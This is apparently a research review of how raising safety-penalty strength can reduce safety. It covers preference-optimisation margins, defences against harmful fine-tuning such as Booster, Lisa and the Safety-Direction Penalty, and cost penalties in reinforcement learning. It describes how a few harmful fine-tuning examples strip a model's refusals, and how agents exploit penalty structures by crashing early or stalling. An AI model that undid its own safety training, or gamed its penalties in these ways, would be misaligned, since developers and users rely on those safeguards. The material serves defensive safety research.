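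### Why the harmless share fell at high C

BSO edits the data in the same way as SafeDPO but uses a different family of losses. With β = 0.1, even C = 5, the lowest setting in the BSO sweep, would make the ideal policy almost perfectly safe. The drop in harmless answers beyond C = 30 must therefore come from how training works.

Nguyen and colleagues show that C doesn't alter the direction in which a pair moves the model. It alters only how much the pair counts. In their preferred loss, a pair's weight is

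(R^(1+k) + R^(−k))/4

where k is a second setting, which they put at 0.2 for the sweep. For two safe answers, R starts at 1 and the weight at 0.5. For a safe answer preferred to an unsafe one, R starts at e^C, which makes the weight about 100 at C = 5 and about 10¹⁵ at C = 30.

They blame weights like these for numerical problems at large C, and recommend swapping and dropping pairs so that C can stay moderate. The swap is essential with this loss because the weight is always positive, so each pair pushes the model towards whichever answer is labelled as preferred. If that answer is unsafe and the other is safe, R starts at e^(−C), and the weight grows from 0.5 at C = 0 to about 100 at C = 30. Without the swap, a heavier penalty would therefore push the model harder towards the unsafe answer. In theory, the same pair with the opposite label would more than cancel this push, but a real dataset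 usually labels each pair only once.

A second sweep in the same paper supports the numerical explanation. Nguyen and colleagues held C at 30 and raised k from 0 to 1. The table compares the two sweeps by the starting weight of a safe–unsafe pair.

| C | k | Starting weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | Best result in both sweeps |
| 30 | 0.5 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | Somewhat worse, still usable |
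| 30 | 0.6 | 2 × 10²⁰ | Helpfulness and harmlessness both collapse |
| 40 | 0.2 | 2 × 10²⁰ | Harmlessness drops |
| 30 | 1.0 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Helpfulness and harmlessness both collapse |
| 50 | 0.2 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Harmlessness still below its peak |

Both sweeps first go wrong at the same starting weight, although they reach it in different ways. A limit on the size of numbers the computer can store may explain this. Nguyen and colleagues cap the length of the gradient, which software usually measures by squaring the gradient's entries. The number formats common in such training can't store values above about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the calculation fails once the length passes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The weight is only one factor in the gradient's length, so the two sweeps may agree partly by luck. Logging the gradient at each setting would test this explanation.

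Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that at high C the model becomes too cautious, and that the extra caution no longer makes it more harmless. This could explain why the harmless share would level off or why helpfulness would fall, but not why the harmless share would drop, because a refusal normally counts as harmless.

Results from XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, also count against it. Kim and colleagues found that SafeDPO was both the most cautious and the most harmless of five safety-trained models. It refused 12.4% of the safe prompts, at least in part, and gave harmless answers to all of the unsafe ones. The other four refused between 1.2% and 4% of the safe prompts and gave harmless answers to between 81.5% and 86% of the unsafe ones. Counting refusals at each value of C would test the caution explanation directly.

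SafeDPO's loss gives a pair the weight R/(1 + R), which can't exceed 1 however large the margin. That may be why margins of up to 20 did it no visible harm. The weight in BSO's loss has no upper limit, and at k = 0.2 it never drops below about 0.38, however strongly the model favors the safe answer. On a safe–unsafe pair, the loss can therefore keep falling without limit, the same problem that makes gradient ascent collapse in unlearning.

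The sweep used one half-billion-parameter model and one dataset. The test set has about 3,000 prompts, so random variation in which prompts were chosen would move the harmless share by only a percentage point or two. Random variation between training runs could matter more, and measuring it would require repeating the training at each C.

### Loosening the tie to the reference model

Developers can also strengthen safety training by lowering β, which lets the model move further from the reference model. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, used DPO to train a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. In the second stage they varied the number of training steps and the ratio β/λ, where λ is the weight on safety (a Lagrange multiplier). They measured safety on requests for adult content, the weakest category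 for existing models. A smaller β/λ made the model safer. Longer training often did too, though the gains eventually levelled off. Helpfulness fell, which is the usual trade-off, and models trained at the most extreme settings sometimes produced corrupted text.

They traced part of the lost helpfulness to a general bias. After safety training, the model gave higher scores to words that begin a refusal, even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. Subtracting this bias as the model wrote its answers made the model more helpful at the same level of safety.

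Cleaning the data had much the same effect as strengthening the penalty. Tran and colleagues removed 577 of 26,872 pairs because a classifier rated the preferred answer as clearly less safe than the rejected one. With the same training settings, the model became significantly safer but less helpful, which put it on roughly the same trade-off curve as changing β/λ does.

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), safety also improved as a strength setting increased. The method separately adjusts how hard training pushes on the preferred answer and on the rejected one.

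Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. At β = 0.01, the quality of the answers collapsed, and the rate of successful attacks was no longer a useful measure of safety, because a model that writes nonsense gives an attacker no instructions even though it hasn't learned to refuse.

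## Can a penalty that guards safety during fine-tuning destroy it?

Yes. Companies that offer language models often let customers fine-tune them, and a few harmful examples in a customer's data can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Booster adds a penalty meant to prevent this, but at the strongest settings, the fine-tuned models gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as they did without the penalty.

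### How fine-tuning undoes safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning then changes the model's parameters for another purpose, and the customer's loss doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a safety-trained, seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 5,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task. The harmful score was 34.6% when all the examples were harmless and 49.1% when 5% of them paired harmful requests with harmful answers. Task accuracy was 95.3% in both cases, so it did not reveal the problem. The loss on the original safety examples also rose with the share of harmful data, which suggests that the model was forgetting its safety training.

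In Booster, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful examples and sentiment examples separately. The harmful examples quickly lowered the model's loss on harmful answers, including answers it had never seen, and the harmful score rose. The sentiment examples barely changed the harmful score.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model less safe. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in a three-billion-parameter (3B) Qwen2.5 model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B version. It did not rise in the 14B version or in two small models from other families. After fine-tuning, a simple classifier could still tell from the 3B and 7B models'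 internal states whether a request was harmful, with about 98% accuracy, so the models had kept that information but acted on it less often.

### Before release or during fine-tuning

A developer can add a penalty during the original safety training to make the model harder to corrupt later, or during fine-tuning to limit what the customer's data can change.

The first option needs extra computation only once. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Booster lengthened safety training from 0.54 to 1.86 hours but added no time to each customer's fine-tuning. However, the developer has to choose the penalty without knowing what data or training settings the customer will use. With Booster, the harmful score was 4.8% when 5% of the customer's examples were harmful and 25.5% when 20% were. With 10% harmful data, enlarging the customer's dataset from 1,000 to 2,500 examples raised the score from 8.3% to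 50.9%, which was still below the 75.3% measured without Booster.

Other defences of this kind can give little or no protection. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) tested two with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, a fifth of them harmful, and a learning rate ten times the one in the Booster tests. The harmful scores were 77.9% and 81.5%, against 79.4% with no defence. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also calls such defences fragile, because a few fine-tuning steps can still teach the model harmful knowledge.

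A penalty during fine-tuning acts on the customer's actual data, but it competes with the task the customer wants the model to learn, and the developer has to apply it again for every job.

### How Booster trains a model

Booster belongs to the first group. Its objective is f(w) + λP(w), where f is the loss on refusals and P is the drop in the harmful loss h after one simulated harmful step of length α.

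A more obvious penalty would reward the model for a high harmful loss. Huang and colleagues tried this first, and the model collapsed into repeating a single word whatever the prompt. Gradient ascent causes the same runaway behaviour in unlearning. Penalising the drop in harmful loss doesn't directly reward the model for making that loss enormous.

The exact gradient of P is expensive, because the direction of the simulated step changes with w and following that change requires second derivatives. Booster treats the direction as fixed, which gives the update

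w_new = w − η (∇f(w) + λ [∇h(w) − ∇h(w − α g)])

where g is the harmful gradient scaled to length one. Each update needs three gradient calculations, one for f and two for h. The terms that the shortcut drops are small when α is small, but they grow with α squared, so a long simulated step can make the update a poor guide to lowering P.

In the main tests, Llama2-7B trained for 20 passes on 5,000 harmful requests with safe answers, while the penalty used another 5,000 with harmful answers. The model then went through ordinary fine-tuning on partly harmful data.

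### The reversals in λ and α

The table shows Booster's results for different values of λ, with α at 0.1.

| λ | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 25.6% | 93.4% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 93.6% |
| 20 | 5.2% | 93.5% |
| 50 | 23.4% | 93.6% |
| 100 | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The penalty did almost nothing up to λ = 1, worked well from 5 to 20, and had lost most, possibly all, of its benefit by 50. Setting either λ or α to zero leaves plain fine-tuning, yet the paper's three results for plain fine-tuning are 27.0%, 31.8% and 33.7%. Repeated training can evidently shift the score by several points, so the 23.4% at λ = 50 is weak evidence of any protection, but this variation can't explain a score of 77.2%.

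Lengthening the simulated step also caused a reversal, this time with λ at 5.

| α | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.01 | 4.7% | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| 0.5 | 72.4% | 92.7% |
| 1 | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 92.0% |

As with λ, task accuracy did not reveal the safety problem at α = 0.5. Accuracy at α = 1 might have made someone suspicious, but α = 5 was nearly as unsafe and had higher task accuracy.

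Raising α did more than put extra weight on the same measurement. If the simulated step were short enough, the harmful loss would fall by about α‖∇h(w)‖, so λP would be about λα‖∇h(w)‖ and only the product λα would matter. But the harmful score was 5.2% when the product was 2 (λ = 20, α = 0.1) and 72.4% when it was 2.5 (λ = 5, α = 0.5).

### What went wrong at high strength?

Huang and colleagues suggest that when λ is too large, the model probably can't optimise the safety loss f well. For α, they suggest that long steps make training unstable and no longer resemble the changes that real harmful data would cause. They did not test these explanations.

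Raising the penalty weight λ can increase the task loss even when training is stable and reaches an exact minimum. In Booster, the task loss is the loss on refusals, so a perfectly trained model could still refuse less at λ = 100 than at λ = 20.

A model can also have a small Booster penalty P without being safe, if it already gives harmful answers a high probability. The harmful loss h can't go below zero, so no step can reduce it by more than its current value, and P is never larger than h. The term f is supposed to rule out such a model, but its relative influence shrinks as λ grows.

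Some evidence suggests that training moves in this direction. During ordinary safety training, the loss on harmful answers rose from 1.58 to 3.92. With Booster, it ended at only 1.74, which Huang and colleagues call a strange phenomenon. A loss of 3.92 corresponds to an average probability of about 2% for each token of a harmful answer, and a loss of 1.74 to about 18%. At moderate settings, the model can still be safe, because it can refuse in its first few words and never reach the harmful text. A Gemma2-9B model trained with Booster gave unsafe answers only 0.7% of the time before fine-tuning.

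Another sweep varied the number of harmful examples that the penalty used. The harmful score was 5.1% with 50 examples, 54.0% with 20 and 65.9% with five. Huang and colleagues conclude that so few examples can't represent harmful training properly. That would explain why the defence failed, but not why the scores rose well above the roughly 30% expected from an ineffective defence. A model can easily memorise five harmful answers, which would bring both h and P on those answers close to zero and might also teach it to comply. This is a guess, but measuring the harmful score of these models before fine-tuning would be a simple way to check it. The same measurement at λ = 100 would show whether the strong penalty had already destroyed refusal or had only made it easier to undo.

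λ is hard to tune. Huang and colleagues found that the best values of λ and α depend on the customer's task, but the developer trains the model once, before knowing the tasks. Some later defences, including Antibody, instead adjust a weight at every training step.

### When the penalty covers more layers

A penalty can also become stronger by covering more of the network. Zhu and colleagues designed the Safety-Direction Penalty for fine-tuning on reasoning problems. They first ran the original model on 520 harmful requests, each once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer, and recorded its internal state at every layer. The average difference between the two states, scaled to length one, is that layer's safety direction S. The displacement of a layer is

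d = (state after fine-tuning − original state) · S

A negative d means that fine-tuning moved the layer towards compliance. The training objective is

task loss + γ × (average of d² over the penalised layers)

where γ is the penalty's weight. The penalty needs no harmful examples during training, because it compares the two models' states on the reasoning problems themselves.

The researchers chose which layers to penalise by measuring how much fine-tuning displaced each layer's states on harmful and harmless requests. In the 7B model, the ratio of harmful to harmless displacement was highest in layers 15 to 19, and penalising those layers worked. Extending the penalty to layer 23 removed much of the benefit. The table gives the average displacement in each part of the network, whose last layer is layer 27.

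| Layers penalised | Harmful answers | Layers 15–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layer 24 | Layers 25–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | −7.08 | −15.06 | −19.30 | −103.97 |
| 15–19 | 11.3% | 0.05 | 0.56 | −2.66 | −104.35 |
| 15–23 | 19.3% | 0.00 | 0.03 | −5.90 | −47.26 |

The reversal is partial, since 19.3% is still better than no penalty. Zhu and colleagues explain it by displacement compensation, in which suppressing movement in some layers still allows movement in others. They note that layers 21 to 23 changed more on harmless requests than on harmful ones, so much of the ordinary learning probably happened there. Penalising those layers would force that learning into deeper ones, and displacement in layer 24 did more than double.

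Later layers can compensate for a penalty on earlier ones because each layer adds its own change to the state it receives. Suppose training on the task would normally make six consecutive layers each shift the state towards compliance by 1, for a total of 6. If a penalty stops the first two from shifting it, the other four can reach the same total by adding 1.5 each. The penalised quantity is then zero, but the state that determines the answer is the same as it would be without the penalty. Safety Anchor's result at layer 2 fits this pattern, since later layers seemed to rebuild the harmful output.

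The displacements in the 7B model don't fully support this account. Layer 24 moved much less with the wide penalty than with none, and layers 25 to 27 moved less than half as far as with the narrow penalty. Overall, the network stayed closer to the original along the safety direction when the penalty covered more layers, yet it gave more harmful answers. Either layer 24 matters far more than the layers after it, or displacement along a single direction doesn't measure everything that makes the model safe.

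### Compensation in the smaller model

Compensation is clearer in the 3B model, which has 36 layers. When Zhu and colleagues penalised only layers 20 and 21, the average size of the displacement in layers 22 to 26 was 2.8 times what it was without a penalty. The table adds a second safety metric, accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

| Layers penalised | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | Average displacement, layers 27–35 |
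|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 57.9% | −2.81 |
| 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% | −5.37 |
| 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% | −3.01 |
| 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% | 0.16 |

The 14-layer penalty gave the best result on both metrics, so a wider penalty helped this model even though it hurt the larger one. The narrower penalties ranked differently on the two metrics. The two-layer penalty caused the most displacement elsewhere and was worse than no penalty on SafetyBench, but it led to fewer harmful answers than the seven-layer penalty.

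The 10.0% rate for the 14-layer penalty may also understate the harm. The judge, another language model, saw only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. Zhu and colleagues sorted the 300 responses by type and found that 181 had fallen into repetitive loops. All 181 counted as refusals, although 56 contained some harmful content before the response broke off. Counting those 56 as harmful would raise the rate from 10.0% to 28.7%. The same adjustment gives 26.3% for the seven-layer penalty and 18.3% for the two-layer one, so the 14-layer penalty would go from best to worst. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from harmful text moving into a part of the response that the metric ignores.

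The penalty reduced harm differently in the 7B model, mostly by suppressing the habit of reasoning at length that the fine-tuning data had taught. The share of responses to harmful requests that began with extended reasoning fell from 60% to 18%, but the responses that still began that way were about as likely to be harmful as before.

### Varying the penalty's weight

An appendix to the study reports a sweep of γ for the 3B model, with layers 19 to 32 penalised throughout.

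| γ | Harmful answers | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 64.9% |
| 0.05 | 10.3% | 67.4% |
| 0.1 | 18.0% | 67.7% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 69.6% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 66.6% |

Every penalty weight did better than no penalty on both metrics, but there was no clear turning point. The harmful rate was lowest at the smallest weight, jumped at 0.1, and then fell. Zhu and colleagues chose γ = 0.5 as the best balance between safety and reasoning ability.

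Each configuration had one training run and 300 test prompts. The rise from 10.3% to 18.0% between neighbouring weights is almost as large as the 8-point rise from extending the 7B penalty to layer 23. If a single run can deviate that much, the 7B model's reversal needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it. Booster's reversal is much larger, at about 70 points, and appears when either of two settings is varied.

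### A constraint that kept lowering harm

Lisa works during fine-tuning, and raising its strength made the model safer across almost the whole tested range. It alternates between 100 training steps on safe answers to harmful requests and 900 steps on the customer's data. In each phase, it adds a proximal term, which penalises distance from the parameters at the end of the previous phase:

(ρ/2) ‖w − w_previous‖²

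Without this term, the long phases on customer data move the model far from its safe behaviour, and the short safety phases don't fully restore it. The table shows Huang and colleagues' sweep of ρ with 10% harmful data.

| ρ | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 95.4% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 95.9% |
| 0.1 | 47.4% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 95.9% |
| 1 | 40.9% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 94.6% |
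| 10 | 36.3% | 94.5% |

The one-point rise at ρ = 0.01 could easily be due to chance. A model trained only on the safety examples scored about 34%, so ρ = 10 removed most of the harm that fine-tuning had added.

As ρ grows without limit, Lisa's model stays fixed at the safety-trained model that the developer started with. It would be useless for the customer's task but no less safe than before. Booster at a very large λ would instead select the model with the smallest P, which isn't guaranteed to refuse. The Safety-Direction Penalty lies in between, because even an infinite γ constrains only the chosen layers, and only along one direction. Lisa's proximal term also helps the optimisation. Huang and colleagues prove that the alternating procedure converges if ρ is larger than a constant that describes how quickly the loss's gradient can change.

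The proximal term also makes the model learn less. With that term alone and no safety examples, the average harmful score fell from 48.3% to 32.5%, lower than the full method's 39.6%, but average task accuracy fell from 95.3% to 87.0%.

Lisa lost much more task accuracy under other training settings. In the Antidote tests, Huang and colleagues gave Lisa only 100 fine-tuning examples, and its accuracy on the sentiment task was 26.7%, compared with 92.2% for undefended fine-tuning. On school mathematics problems, Lisa had a harmful score of 54.8% after five passes through the data, but the model solved only 4.5% of the problems, about as many as before fine-tuning. After ten passes it solved 21.7%, but the harmful score rose to 71.5%, which suggests that much of the earlier safety came from the model's failure to learn the task.

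LDIFS, a defence that penalises changes in internal features, had a similar problem. After 20 passes, the model fine-tuned with LDIFS solved 6.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 21.9% without a defence, and its harmful score still reached 68.5%.

Antidote itself adds no penalty. After fine-tuning, it deletes the parameters that seem most important for harmful answers. Deleting 1% gave a harmful score of 73.6% and a task accuracy of 95.0%. Deleting 25% lowered these to 57.0% and 80.1%, again showing a trade-off between safety and accuracy.

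A developer can combine two defenses instead of relying on one strong penalty. Huang and colleagues applied Booster before release and Lisa during fine-tuning, then tested the resulting model on the mathematics problems. The harmful score was 9.5% with Booster alone, 10.0% with Lisa alone and 2.0% with both. The model with both defenses solved 13.6% of the problems, more than Lisa's 11.8% but fewer than Booster's 18.1%.

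## Why can a higher cost penalty make a reinforcement learning agent less safe?

A higher penalty can destabilise an agent's training, stop it from exploring, or lead it to avoid one hazard by running into another. But the cost fell as the penalty rose in most of the sweeps described here, and none had a reversal as large as Booster's.

### Constrained decision problems

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent usually receives a reward for progress on its task and a cost for harm, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Let J_R(π) and J_C(π) be the average total reward and average total cost of a policy π. Designers normally discount both totals, so each step counts slightly less than the one before.

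The designer chooses a limit d on the cost, and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit into a penalty, which gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

Here λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. If the designer fixes λ, the term λd is a constant, and the agent simply maximises its reward minus λ times its cost. The alternative is to adjust λ during training:

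λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it, at a speed set by η. Suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions per episode (one attempt at the task) and η = 1. If the agent averages 0.25 collisions per episode, λ grows by 0.2 at each update, but once the agent stops colliding, λ shrinks by only 0.05 at each update.

An adaptive multiplier makes strength curves hard to interpret because training changes λ. If the runs that end with the highest λ are also the least safe, the agent's failures may have raised λ. Runs with a fixed λ don't have this problem, and the earlier proof also applies to them, so an agent that exactly maximised J_R − λJ_C could never have a higher expected cost at a higher λ.

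### The SafeLife sweeps

SafeLife is a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules. The agent performs a task among patterns of living cells, and any damage it does to other patterns counts as a side effect. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes sweeps of the side-effect penalty λ on three tasks.

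In pattern removal, changing λ had little effect on performance or safety while λ was small. Above about 0.35, the agent quickly got worse at its task, and its side effects then fell to nearly zero because it had stopped pursuing reward. Weights & Biases found that both safety and performance suffered at values in between. If side effects rose before they fell, raising λ made the agent less safe over a narrow range, but if they only stayed high, it made the agent less useful without making it safer.

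Either way, training probably missed the optimum in that range. If an agent trained at a lower λ earns more reward than one trained at a higher λ and causes no more side effects, it also scores higher under the stronger penalty. Training that found the optimum at the higher λ would therefore not have produced the worse agent.

In pattern creation, agents could get a fairly high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. The overall score was

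75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

where length is the number of steps taken. A reward of 0.5 adds 37.5 points, which a side-effect value of 0.19 cancels out. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, which was worse than doing nothing.

In the navigation task, the agent had to reach an exit by crossing either fragile green patterns or robust yellow ones, which recover from small disturbances. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the damage remained substantial at every λ, and no agent reliably learned to avoid the fragile patterns by taking the yellow route.

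### When the multiplier swamps learning

Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward, minus penalties, that will follow an action. The agent then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. A large penalty weight λ makes the penalties in these predictions very large. With a discount of 1% per step, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a total discounted cost of 100, so at λ = 1,000 the critic has to predict a penalty of 100,000. If the task itself is worth 10 points, an error of 0.1% in that prediction is 100 points, or ten times the value of the task.

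Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure deliberately. They trained an agent to move around a video-game arena without touching the ground, a rule it could never obey. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced the rule with one the agent could obey and trained for another 2.5 million. Because the agent kept breaking the impossible rule, its multiplier grew without limit. The critic's error diverged and the agent's performance collapsed.

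Their solution was to normalise the multipliers. With one constraint, the penalty's weight becomes

λ = e^z / (e^a + e^z)

where a is a constant and z rises while the agent breaks the rule. The reward gets the remaining weight, 1 − λ. Weights of 1 on the reward and 999 on the penalty would become 0.001 and 0.999. With normalisation, the multiplier and the critic's error stayed bounded in the same experiment.

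Dividing both weights by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, so the success of this fix suggests that optimisation instability, not the objective, caused the collapse. The experiment used an adaptive multiplier and a rule that was impossible to satisfy, so it shows how the failure happens but doesn't measure how common it is.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) encountered the same problem in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, where the multiplier applied to a performance requirement rather than a cost. They required robots to reach a minimum level of performance with as little effort as possible. The multiplier, λ, could grow very large early in training, before the robot had learned its task, so they divided the whole objective by λ + 1 to keep the critic's values bounded.

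### Oscillation around the limit

A strong penalty can also push an agent back and forth across the limit. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, trained a simulated car to follow another closely while keeping at least 2 metres behind it for 40 steps. They required a 90% chance of success in one experiment and 99.9% in another. One of the methods they tested subtracts

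½ K × (shortfall)²

from the objective, where the shortfall is how far the chance of staying safe is below the target. K is the penalty's strength, and the push towards safety is K times the shortfall.

This push disappears once the car reaches the target, so even perfect training would leave the car slightly short of it. If it takes a push of 1 to balance the reward for following closely, the shortfall would be about 8 percentage points at K = 12 and about 1 point at K = 80. A larger K is therefore safer in theory, but it also makes the correction stronger, so the car can overshoot into very cautious driving, where the penalty is zero, and then drift back towards the car in front.

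Peng and colleagues found that neither penalty strength, K = 12 or K = 80, met either safety target, and that K = 80 also made training oscillate. Since both failed, this doesn't clearly show that the stronger penalty was less safe. But when a policy oscillates, its safety depends partly on when training stops.

Their own method adds a running total of past shortfalls to the push. They varied K from 3.75 to 60, with a target of a 90% chance of staying safe. The average chance was 89.5% at the lowest K, peaked at 91.6% at K = 30, and fell to 88.2% at K = 60. The reported variation over five runs grew from ±0.1 points at the lowest K to ±6.6 at the highest, so the final drop could be chance. The growing spread is also a safety problem, because a developer who trains only one car could get one much less safe than average.

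### Agents that stop exploring

An agent learns to avoid obstacles partly by hitting them. If the penalty for each collision is very large, the agent may learn to stay still before it learns to move around them. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without touching a spherical obstacle. Each collision ended the episode and carried a penalty of 20, 100, 200 or 1,000 points.

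With a penalty of 20 points, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. Penalties of 100 and 200 points gave similar rewards, but the arm had half as many collisions at 200. At 1,000 points, the arm stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. Collisions still fell, so in these results the highest penalty made the arm less useful without making it less safe.

Roy and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they imposed five rules at once. The agent learned to obey all five but failed its task entirely, because it could hardly change its behaviour without breaking a rule. When they also required it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, the agent had a reason to pass through worse policies to find a better one, and it eventually completed the task while satisfying the rules.

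Exploring less during training makes an agent less safe when standing still is dangerous. In one of Peng and colleagues' tests with real robots, an obstacle suddenly turned and drove towards their robot, which had to swerve. An agent that had only learned to stay near its starting position would be poorly prepared to do this. Measuring collisions only among stationary obstacles would not reveal the problem.

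### When avoiding one hazard creates another

Tanner (2022), in *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make simulated cars drive more smoothly. At each step, every car paid a penalty of

(k/τ) × |forward speed| × |turning speed|

where τ is the maximum number of steps in an episode and k sets the penalty's strength. As k rose, the seven cars drove and turned more slowly, as Tanner intended, but they crashed more often. Tanner's explanation is that the penalty discouraged the sharp turns that cars needed to escape dangerous situations.

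The formula helps explain this result because it does not penalize a car for driving straight ahead, however fast, but penalizes a car that swerves around another for both its speed and its turn. As k increased, turning speed fell to its final level much sooner than forward speed did. Because the penalty for a crash stayed the same, a higher k increased the penalty for swerving relative to the penalty for crashing.

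The penalty steadily improved smoothness but increased crashes, so whether this counts as a reversal depends on which of the two is the safety metric. The case resembles evasion, because the smoothness penalty didn't measure crashes.

### When an early crash pays

If a crash ends the episode, the agent avoids all the penalties it would have received later. Roy and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that penalties can teach an agent to end an episode as soon as possible.

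Suppose a delivery robot is 50 steps from its goal, in a corridor where it is always close to people. It loses 0.1λ points per step, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for driving close to people. It gains 20 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for a crash, which ends the episode. Continuing to the goal scores 20 − 5λ and crashing at once scores −10, so if the designer raises λ above 6, the robot scores higher by crashing.

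Raising the penalty for the crash itself has the opposite effect. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, the arm lost points at every step equal to its distance from the target, and some targets were out of reach. If the arm could get no closer than 0.15 metres, it would lose 30 points by waiting out all 200 steps, compared with 20 for a collision at the lowest penalty setting. Pham and colleagues report that at that setting the arm sometimes had reason to hit the obstacle and start again. With a collision penalty of 100 points, crashing would have lost more points than waiting.

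Hao (2026) may have encountered the same incentive in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal beyond two pillars it could not observe. In preliminary runs, touching a pillar ended the episode, and the collision rate during training rose to 100% when the reward had no term for keeping away from the pillars. Hao treats this as a failure to learn.

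We can check whether crashing would have increased the arm's total reward by using the coefficients from the main experiments. At every step, the reward fell by the arm's distance from the goal in metres plus 0.05. A collision subtracted 0.2, and reaching the goal added 5. The table gives approximate totals for an arm that starts 0.35 metres from its goal, with rewards discounted by 1% per step, as in the experiments.

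| Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 10 steps | +2.7 |
| Hit a pillar after 3 steps | −1 |
| Stay 0.35 metres away for all 100 steps | −25 |

A fully trained arm should therefore go to the goal. But an arm that hasn't yet learned to get there earns a much higher reward by crashing than by wandering. If every attempt to reach the goal ended in either success or wandering until time ran out, the arm would need to succeed about 87% of the time for trying to earn more reward than crashing. The collision penalty would have to be about 25, or 125 times the default, to make crashing as bad as wandering.

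The incentive is strong enough to explain the collapse, but a simpler explanation could also be that the arm heads directly for its goal. A straight line from the start to any of the goals passes through at least one pillar, so the arm would crash every time, even if it gained nothing by ending the episode, and would never get far enough to discover the bonus. Penalizing a crashed arm for its unused steps could separate the two explanations. If it still crashed in every episode, early termination would not be the cause.

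### Raising the robot arm's collision penalty

In the main experiments, Hao let the arm pass through the pillars and penalized it for every step inside one. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in the tests. Because the arm couldn't observe the pillars, it followed the same path whatever their size, so testing with larger pillars showed how much margin it had learned to leave.

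Hao then raised the collision penalty to see whether that alone would produce a margin. Safe success is the share of attempts in which the arm reached the goal without colliding. The last row adds penalties for coming within 80 mm of a pillar and for going over the top.

| Collision penalty | Training runs | Average clearance in training conditions | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
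|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.2, with distance penalty | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Hao treats the results at 0.2 and 5 as indistinguishable, although the drop from 32.9% to 24.4% looks like a reversal followed by a recovery. The clearances support Hao's view, since they differ by 0.3 mm and the variation between runs gives that difference a standard error of about 3 mm. Both average clearances are also close to 10 mm, the amount the radius grew in the 40 mm test, so small differences between runs decided whether many attempts ended in a collision.

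A penalty of 10 did cut the collision rate at the training radius, from 6.5% to 1.0%. But with the largest pillars, only two of the ten runs stayed above 50% safe success, compared with all 30 runs that used the distance penalty.

The difference arises because the collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar. An arm that misses by 1 mm gets the same penalty as one that misses by 50 mm, so the shorter path scores better. The distance penalty grows as the arm gets closer, so training favors paths that leave more room. That margin made the path about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached its goal in 93.5% of attempts, compared with 99.0% without the two added terms.

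### Sweeps of fixed multipliers

Other sweeps also show that a higher fixed penalty usually reduces the cost it penalises. Bohez and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while penalising its power use. They tried four penalty coefficients in each of six settings: five target speeds and one setting with no cap on the reward for speed. The stronger penalty led to a lower power cost in 17 of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring coefficients, and the cost rose by just over 1% in the other. At the strongest penalty, the robot stood still whatever its target speed.

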